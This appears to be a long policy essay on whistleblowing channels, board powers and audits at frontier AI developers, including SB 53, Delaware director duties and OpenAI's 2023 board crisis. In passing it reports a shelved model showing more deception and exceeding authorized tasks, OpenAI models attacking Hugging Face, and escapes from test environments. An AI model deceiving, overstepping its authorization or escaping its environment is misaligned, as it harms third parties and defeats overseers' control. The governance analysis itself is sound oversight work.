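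The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty doesn't cover an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but read literally, the exception doesn't forbid the company to show them the report. This part of the statute also doesn't bar an accused executive from supervising the investigation, set a deadline for it, or require the company to delay a release in the meantime.

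The statute also protects fewer people than may use the channel. An honest belief is enough to file, but protection from retaliation under the same section requires reasonable cause for that belief. The report must also go to a suitable person, such as someone with authority over the employee or a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An honest tester who badly misreads a result could use the channel properly and still fall outside this protection. OpenAI's policy blurs the two standards by defining good faith as a *reasonable* belief, which is stricter than the term's ordinary meaning.

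AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly sharing with directors, or a separate path for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI must do the first two for covered employees even if the policy omits them, but staff who read only the policy won't know to ask for them. The policy does let everyone who works for OpenAI use the anonymous line, so people don't have to work out whether they are covered employees.

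### What the other developers disclose

Much less is public about the rest. Four of the companies answered a survey for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers on safety. The answers are the companies' own descriptions and predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 revisions.

| Does the policy explicitly include... | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
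|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credible dangers that may break no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading statements about AI capabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technical protection of anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalties for people who retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A procedure for investigating retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

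xAI's policy, on its own account, covered only violations of law. OpenAI's omission of misleading statements is also notable, because in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case the false description of the test results is what the researcher can most easily prove. None of the four listed concrete remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation, for people who suffer retaliation.

All four told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders can do little to check this. OpenAI also claimed to fully protect disclosures to outside parties. The question it was answering included journalists and civil-society groups, but its attached note mentioned only government agencies.

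The companies gave few reasons for keeping their policies private. Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, and did so about a month later. xAI confirmed that it had a non-public policy but gave no explanation. Google DeepMind counted its policy as public and pointed to Google's code of conduct. AIWI disagrees and classed Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have published nothing or only fragments. It also cites a study of more than 70 companies' reporting systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. Microsoft appears in neither AIWI's ratings nor the Future of Life Institute's survey, which also has no answers from Meta.

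AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, so companies would lose nothing by publishing them, and it is hard to think of a good counterargument. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Figures on how many reports a company receives, how they end, and how many of the people who file them still work there a year later would be more informative than any policy, but no developer in AIWI's ratings regularly publishes any of them.

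### A concern filed six weeks before a release

Suppose a tester at a large developer files an anonymous report on Tuesday, October 13, and the company plans to release the model on Tuesday, November 24. The table combines SB 53's requirements with OpenAI's deadlines for handling misconduct reports, which are the most specific that any developer has published. It assumes the company uses calendar quarters.

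| Date | Day | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| October 13 | 0 | The tester files the report |
| October 15 | 2 | Acknowledgment, under OpenAI's policy |
| November 12 | 30 | First update, under OpenAI's policy; SB 53's first monthly update falls due at about the same time |
| November 24 | 42 | The company releases the model |
| December 31 | 79 | Last day to share the report with directors, if the company has not yet done its sharing for the quarter |
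| March 31 | 169 | Last day to share it, if the company did its fourth-quarter sharing before October 13 |

The company could meet every deadline and still leave its directors unaware of the report until five weeks after the release. In the worst case, they would learn of it 18 weeks after the release, because a company that shares reports early in one quarter and late in the next can leave almost six months between the two. Even if the company shares reports every 13 weeks, the chance that it does so within any given six-week period is 6/13, or 46%. Directors who rely on the statutory minimum are therefore slightly more likely to hear of such a concern after the release than before it.

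Anthropic's promise to notify the board promptly once it substantiates a serious report helps if the investigation is quick. If a model is due for release in six weeks and the investigation takes three, the board should have most of the remaining three weeks to act. If the investigation takes seven weeks, the model will already be out. But a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct reaches a board member when the employee files it. Two employees with the same evidence could therefore reach the board months apart, depending on whom they accuse.

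A company can tell directors about a concern before the next quarterly report, and OpenAI's Compliance team can refer one to the board's safety committee at any time. The person raising the concern can make this more likely by putting the release date in the first line and asking who will decide before then. When the model is already in internal use, the risk is already present and no release date sets a deadline, so quarterly reporting is even less suitable.

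### Does internal reporting work?

In the largest study of corporate hotlines, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. A high number of reports is therefore probably a sign of a healthy company, though an executive might read it as a sign of trouble.

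But this is a correlation, and a well-run company may both attract more reports and break fewer rules even if the hotline itself contributes little. Fines and lawsuits are also better measures of ordinary misconduct than of AI risk, because a lawful but dangerous release leads to neither until something goes badly wrong. And a tester can't use an average over many companies and every kind of complaint to predict whether one report will stop one launch.

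Other evidence has similar problems. EQS, which sells reporting software, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money to misconduct, a third had uncovered over 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. That shows companies can find fraud through these channels, but fraud shows up in financial records.

The risk to the person reporting is better documented. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. A high percentage is expected, since most whistleblowers start internally anyway. Among award winners, 75% did so. If that share is typical of all whistleblowers, those who reported internally first suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who did not: (0.95/0.75) ÷ (0.05/0.25) ≈ 6.3. The comparison is rough because award winners are not typical. Part of the gap must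 arise because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential report it never learns about.

Because of such figures, the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. This advice makes sense for securities fraud, where a regulator can take over the case. It is less convincing when a model is dangerous but no law has been broken, because the company may be the only body that can fix the problem in time.

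AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey suggest that many AI staff don't know, understand or trust their company's channel. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal reporting, which would defeat much of its purpose. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower group. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that similarly found that AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations.

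Better data may come from a survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use, and AIWI plans to publish a report. But respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare companies, so the report won't show which company's channel works best.

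Staff also learn from what happens to colleagues. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company denies any connection.

### Tests that stopped a release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of test results, is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model over safety. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

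This supports OpenAI's view that safety concerns are often best handled in the normal course of work. The company had standards for the model to meet, people with the power to stop the launch took the results seriously, and nobody had to accuse a colleague. An insider may therefore achieve more by getting a concern turned into a required pre-release test than by filing a complaint.

The case is weaker evidence about what happens when staff and management disagree, because management accepted the results. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also does not by itself end a model's use inside the company. The decision did not satisfy every critic. In an essay covered in News Radio 830 KHVH's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticized the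 company's culture and argued for safety measures like those of the nuclear industry.

### Refusing to take part

An employee who can't stop a project can sometimes decline to work on it. Unlike sabotage, refusal is open and leaves the work intact. It also partly addresses Davis's concern about complicity, at least for future work.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people for "refusing to participate in misconduct", and California's general whistleblower statute protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a law or regulation. Both apply only when the activity would break a rule. SB 53's whistleblower section protects disclosures but does not mention refusal. So an engineer who refuses to help launch a dangerous model may have no protection for the refusal if the launch breaks no law or company policy. If the engineer also explains the danger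 to a manager in writing, that disclosure may be protected.

Refusing a task rarely changes much on its own, because the company can reassign it, and the project then loses the person most likely to notice if things get worse. Refusal has much more force when the rules require that person's approval. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, so withholding approval is part of the job.

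### Signs that the channel has failed

The process may have worked even if the insider dislikes the answer. If an independent reviewer has read the logs and can explain why the result doesn't hold up, the insider should take that as evidence against the concern. The insider has more reason to doubt the answer if nobody independent has looked, and can reasonably ask who is investigating, whom they report to, and whether they had a part in the decision. OpenAI's promise to check for conflicts of interest covers only misconduct reports.

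Deadlines now make it easier to judge whether a company has been silent for too long. A large developer that goes more than a month without giving an update on a report covered by SB 53 breaches the statute, and the insider could report that breach to the authorities. Before doing so, someone who reported anonymously should log back in to the hotline, because the investigator may have left questions there. OpenAI, for example, warns that it may be unable to pursue a misconduct report that is too vague.

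The most urgent warning sign is a decision due before the inquiry ends. Neither SB 53 nor the published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI require the company to wait, so an insider who wants a delay has to ask for one, preferably in writing and with the release date included. A refusal matters more when the company can't undo the decision. For example, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

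A report can also get a prompt and courteous reply that doesn't address the concern. If an insider complains that the people who made a decision at OpenAI were wrong, and the company's safety review finds only that they were the right people to make it, the complaint still needs to go to someone who can overrule them. Inside the company, that is usually the board.

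## What directors can do

A board can overrule any executive, but only by voting, so a lone worried director can do little except ask questions and object. Employees who know how boards work can write more useful reports to them, because they can ask for something directors have the power to do. Delaware law governs the duties of directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies are incorporated there.

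### Care, loyalty and oversight

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before making decisions. Courts seldom second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith after reading the relevant material, and most company charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's benefit, not their own, and no charter can excuse a breach of it. Loyalty also requires confidentiality, so a director generally has no right to give a board paper to a journalist, even if the director thinks the public should see it.

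In a 1996 case about illegal payments to doctors by the health company Caremark, the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must also try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. Under later decisions, directors can be liable if they never tried to set up such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened this duty. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its managers had known of positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit go ahead, reasoning that government inspections and general operational briefings did not excuse the board from monitoring the risk most central to the business.

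Model safety is about as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But Caremark claims usually concern breaches of law, and in a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery declined to extend them to ordinary business risk. A dangerous but lawful release might count as business risk. SB 53 makes a Caremark claim more plausible when the release also breaches the developer's published safety framework.

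These lawsuits are hard to win because the stockholder must show bad faith. Directors who read a warning, discuss it and make a poor decision are probably not liable. The duty therefore pressures a board to listen much more than it pressures it to be cautious. An employee can add to that pressure by sending a specific written warning, because directors can't later claim they never knew.

### Whose interests count

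Directors of an ordinary company work for its stockholders. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, and a state attorney general can step in if they neglect it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

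This form gives directors legal protection if they delay a profitable model, but it rarely requires them to delay one. Directors meet their duty to balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public can't sue to enforce that duty, even if they are the people at risk.

### From asking questions to going to court

By default, a Delaware board needs a majority of its directors present to hold a valid meeting, and a majority of those present to pass a decision. The board can also act in writing without a meeting if every director agrees. A company's own rules can set higher requirements.

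| Step | Votes needed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | None | A purpose connected with the director's role |
| Record dissent | None | The facts behind the objection |
| Commission an independent inquiry | A majority of the board, or of a committee with that power | A credible warning that management can't investigate impartially |
| Delay or condition a release | The same | A specific unresolved danger, and a test that would resolve it |
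| Replace the chief executive | A majority of the board | In law, an informed judgment; in practice, documents that will persuade staff and partners |
| Resign with reasons | None | Reasons the director can give without breaching confidentiality |
| Go to a regulator or court | None | A suspected breach of law, or a right the director can enforce personally |

Delaware law gives every director the right to inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's job. If management refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery for an order, and the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. A director worried about a release should ask for the underlying test results, the staff's objections, the date of the decision, and any findings by internal or outside auditors. It is best to ask early, because directors can normally see the legal advice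 the company receives but can lose that access once they and the company are openly in conflict.

An outvoted director can insist that the minutes record the vote and the reasons. This doesn't block the decision, but it shows that the director acted in good faith and formally alerts the other directors to the objection. It also leaves a document that a regulator or a court may later obtain.

If several directors share the concern, they can press for an inquiry by a law firm or technical experts who do no work for management. The board should decide beforehand who will receive the findings and whether it will publish them. An inquiry takes weeks, so the directors may need to delay the release meanwhile. Since they can reverse a delay, they can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than they would need to fire somebody. They should state in the order whether it covers use inside the company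 and what result would end the delay.

A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, though it may owe money under the employment contract. Most of all, it needs a successor who has agreed to serve and an explanation that employees will accept.

A director who resigns loses both their vote and their right to information, so resigning makes most sense for someone who is permanently outnumbered. A director in that position can also report to a regulator. For example, OpenAI's directors can go to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its nonprofit. Courts are less helpful. A director can sue for records or to settle who validly holds office, but the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director who owns no stock can't sue on the company's behalf.

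### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board used the strongest of these powers in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and witnesses at the trial in spring 2026 testified about much of what had happened.

The six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outsiders had come to distrust what Altman told them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also didn't tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India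 without the committee's approval. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was so used to the board being poorly informed that this didn't surprise her.

Two executives' concerns about Altman pushed the board toward a decision. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that she thought Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He said in his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman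 because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, but did not check it with the person she had heard it from. He did not speak to several other people the memo named, because it "didn't occur" to him. He thought he knew whether Altman had wanted GPT-4 Turbo to go through safety review, but later realized he had known this only secondhand.

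The board voted to dismiss Altman on November 16 and announced the decision the next day, naming Murati interim chief executive. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no example. The directors remained reluctant to explain even as the company turned against them. They may have wanted to protect Murati, whose evidence they had relied on. But she was also in touch with Altman about his possible return, which she publicly supported. When he texted to ask how things were going, she replied that they were "very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

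Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that more than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Sutskever signed too. They could easily have carried out the threat, because Microsoft had offered Altman a job and was willing to hire the others. Not everyone signed out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk.

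Over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever opposed the merger, and practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Meanwhile the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outside executive. Altman was back in charge five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

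### Were the directors right?

The directors' best argument is that they couldn't oversee a company whose chief executive they didn't believe. Piedmont Exedra reported McCauley's testimony that the nonprofit structure depended on leadership keeping the board informed, and that senior staff were raising concerns about Altman as the stakes for AI safety rose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who falsely says a model needed no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed facts that Musk's side still had to prove. But he is right that directors should object to false safety reports without waiting for a harmful model.

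The directors also had a reason to act quickly. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety, and there had been talk of removing her. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* recounts testimony that Altman lied to another director by saying McCauley wanted Toner gone. The directors had four of the six votes, and would have had only three if an ally of Altman's had taken Toner's seat.

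Their critics have a strong case on procedure. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticized the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about the review. But Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" in his testimony and blamed the board's inexperience, which supports the finding about procedure.

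WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. This is compatible with the directors' account. They claimed that they couldn't trust the information they would need to notice a dangerous model, not that a particular model was about to hurt people.

When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered, as Sutskever recalled it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's account that a company lawyer tried to intimidate the directors by arguing that they would breach their duties if the company fell apart. Toner was right that a nonprofit's directors have no duty to preserve the company for its own sake. But closing OpenAI would have served the mission only if it reduced the danger, and the same people would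 probably have built the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit in control.

The board could have refused to reinstate Altman, since nobody could lawfully outvote it. But its evidence came largely from two executives who both later backed his return. It also had no support among the staff and never gave them a reason to reconsider. A better-prepared board would have interviewed the people named in the memo, hired its own lawyers, and written an explanation with two or three examples it could defend. Some of these steps would have risked alerting Altman. The board could have reduced that risk by putting him on leave while an outside firm investigated, which the staff might have found easier to accept.

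### What OpenAI's nonprofit can do now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the foundation's powers. The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation usually also weigh stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

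*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article by Fan and Nguyen, proposed requiring AI startups to have such a committee. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's committee does more than observe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more data had caused others, and that the company hadn't pushed back on any of them. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), written by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but points out that nobody outside the company knows which models were involved or why. The reported delay of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't clear evidence of the committee's influence either, because Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes it to researchers' concerns and doesn't mention the board having a role.

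The committee's independence is limited. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, to its board and the committee. He and Kolter are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site. If all 11 vote and a simple majority decides, the two need the votes of four directors who sit on both boards to pass a motion.

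Limited access to information is a bigger weakness. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's board regularly receives, and to any other safety information it gets. But this right doesn't help him if management keeps something from the board. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes from test environments, and found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

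The memorandum addresses the lack of staff by letting the foundation ask the company for employees, research and access to models. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. A committee member who doubts management's account of a test could use this to have engineers repeat the test.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. In late October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks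 the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, as Kingston noted, but a single vacancy ended that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seats as of early October, before the company's stock market listing. Stockholders had filled three seats, and the trust had filled three of its four. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the others had disagreed. The trust would have had to fill its empty seat for its appointees to outvote the others. Even then, they would owe their duties to the company and could not simply take orders from the trust.

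Neither Anthropic's board nor the trust normally approves a release in advance. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any deployment that depends on it, then send both bodies the report and the staff's feedback. The report needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create much of the risk anyway. The trust can demand an outside review of any Risk Report. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait for them.

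The board can still overrule management, since a company policy doesn't take away the board's legal authority. But directors who want to stop a release have to call a meeting and win a vote, and management can go ahead unless they do.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but public investors can't vote out a cautious board, because the seven co-founders' company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. This share lapses once fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Until then, it protects the founders as well as the mission. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust agreement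 isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly how.

Some of Anthropic's investors have influence that doesn't depend on votes. In *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google put about $10 billion into the company around the listing and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both are also suppliers. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its job offers did more than any vote to reverse the board's decision. Directors planning a confrontation at Anthropic would need to know beforehand how its suppliers would respond.

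OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. It would need the foundation's approval to issue shares that can elect directors, and the foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its right to appoint them. Those terms allow a listing that leaves the foundation in control. But Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the company's structure hurt its valuation.

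A listing also makes it easier to sue a public benefit corporation. To enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, stockholders need at least 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed one they need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the $83 offer price and the share count Lichtenberg reports, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $28 billion. A pension fund can easily meet the $2 million threshold, and so can some employees, though they would still have to show that the directors' decision was uninformed, conflicted or beyond reason.

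Investors can sue over misleading statements by directors of a listed company, so lawyers may advise a board in a crisis to say as little as OpenAI's did. But securities rules help a director who resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. The company must report the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director has written explaining the resignation.

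## What auditors, outside evaluators and lawyers can do

Directors who doubt management's account of a test need somebody independent to check it. They could ask an internal auditor, an outside auditor or a model evaluator. These differ in who hires them, what they see and who gets their report.

Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, not to the executives whose work they check. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should adopt the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies already use. The teams that build a product manage its risks, a risk or compliance team supports and challenges them, and internal audit tells the board whether this is working. For example, if an AI developer's safety framework requires a test of whether a model can help make a bioweapon, an internal auditor would check whether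 the company ran the test when required and whether the board got an accurate summary, but wouldn't normally repeat the test.

Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which may have a legal advantage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists covered employees with authority to investigate among the people who can receive protected reports. An internal auditor who assesses catastrophic risks could be such an employee, but outside auditors are not on the list. The main weakness of internal audit is that senior management can capture it. It also depends on auditors who can recognize bad practice in a new field. Schuett cites studies linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but found none on frontier developers.

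An outside auditor works for a separate firm, reads the company's records, interviews its staff and usually reports to the company. A contracted evaluator often has a few weeks with the model before release, and the contract determines who may see the results. The line between auditors and evaluators is not always clear. METR, a non-profit that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, considers itself a research organization, but Schuett counts it as an auditor. If a company followed a weak safety framework, an auditor can truthfully give it a good report. An evaluator can find a dangerous ability without learning whether the company broke any rule.

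### How a financial auditor reaches the regulator

Finance has a clear rule for when an auditor must go over a client's head. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*, applies to the accounting firms that audit listed companies. It works in steps:

1. The auditor finds signs of a possible illegal act, and works out how likely it is and what it might cost the company in fines and damages.
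2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the financial statements, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
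5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. An auditor who resigns at this point must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should know by Wednesday. Private parties can't sue the audit firm over its findings in the report, and the SEC can fine the firm if it willfully fails to send it. The auditor has no discretion at the last step, so a client gains nothing by pleading or threatening. But the earlier steps have no fixed deadlines, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can be slow to conclude that the company's response was inadequate.

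Section 10A covers Google, Meta and Microsoft. It has also covered Anthropic since the company filed to list its shares, and it would cover OpenAI once OpenAI files. But it would rarely bring a safety concern to the SEC. It counts a breach of any law as an illegal act, including a breach of SB 53, so an auditor who learned of one might well have to tell the audit committee. But SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation, which is immaterial to a company with billions in revenue, so the breach would have to threaten much larger losses before the auditor had to take it beyond the audit committee. If a dangerous release breaks no law, Section 10A doesn't require the auditor to tell even the audit committee.

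Accountants don't search for breaches of AI law, but the duty also applies when an audit firm "otherwise becomes aware" of a possible illegal act. An employee could therefore start the process by writing to the firm, but should first find out whether any statute protects such a report.

### Why a lawyer's duty usually stops at the board

The SEC has a similar rule for lawyers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but it doesn't require them to go beyond the board. It applies to in-house and outside lawyers who advise a listed company on securities matters, including what to put in its SEC filings. A lawyer who sees credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a material breach of fiduciary duty, must report it to the company's chief legal officer. The chief legal officer must look into it and, unless there was no violation, try to get the company to respond appropriately.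 If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate answer within a reasonable time, they must report the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. Lawyers call this reporting "up the ladder".

After that, the lawyer *may* tell the SEC without the client's consent, but only in certain cases, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause the company or its investors substantial financial harm. In 2002 the SEC proposed requiring outside lawyers who got no proper response to resign and notify it, a step known as "noisy withdrawal", but it never adopted the proposal.

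Suppose a lawyer working on Anthropic's annual report learns that its description of a model's safety tests is materially false. The SEC's rule requires the lawyer to report this up the company's chain of command. If the description is accurate but the lawyer fears that a lawful release will get people killed, the SEC's rule doesn't apply, and the lawyer has to rely on state ethics rules. New York allows lawyers to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, allows it only to prevent a *criminal* act that is likely to cause such harm. Even under New York's standard, it would be hard to justify disclosure over a 5% chance of catastrophe.

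Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court, unless it used the advice to further a crime or fraud. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't hide an ordinary test log by emailing it to counsel. It belongs to the company, which can waive it and use what an employee told the company's lawyer against that employee. Insiders who want confidential advice for themselves need their own lawyer. If their concern is about lawful conduct, the federal trade secret immunity may not protect them when they show that lawyer secret documents.

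A good reason to treat lawyers differently from auditors is that a company may stop asking its lawyers whether its plans are legal if it expects them to report it. An audit, by contrast, is valuable mainly because outsiders can rely on it.

### Audits and reviews of AI developers

No auditor of an AI developer's safety practices yet has a duty like the one in Section 10A. Existing arrangements differ most in what they let the reviewer disclose.

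| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Must the reviewer tell outsiders? | May the reviewer tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | Anthropic asks for a public report | Yes, except for confidential information |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Anthropic | No stated duty | Not specified |
| White House accord | The company | No stated duty; reports go to a board committee | Depends on the contract |
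| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The company | No; the company publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state | Only as far as the company's confidentiality terms allow |

Anthropic gives the reviewers of its Risk Reports the most freedom. They see the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can publish their concerns about the report and about how Anthropic behaved during the review. They also comment on whether the redacted material matters to their disagreements with Anthropic, so the public could learn that a reviewer thinks the risk is higher than Anthropic claims, and that part of the reason is in a passage the public can't see.

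The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams that depend entirely on work from AI developers. It describes the practice as an experiment, and the review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. One condition is that the model can replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A separate yearly compliance review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

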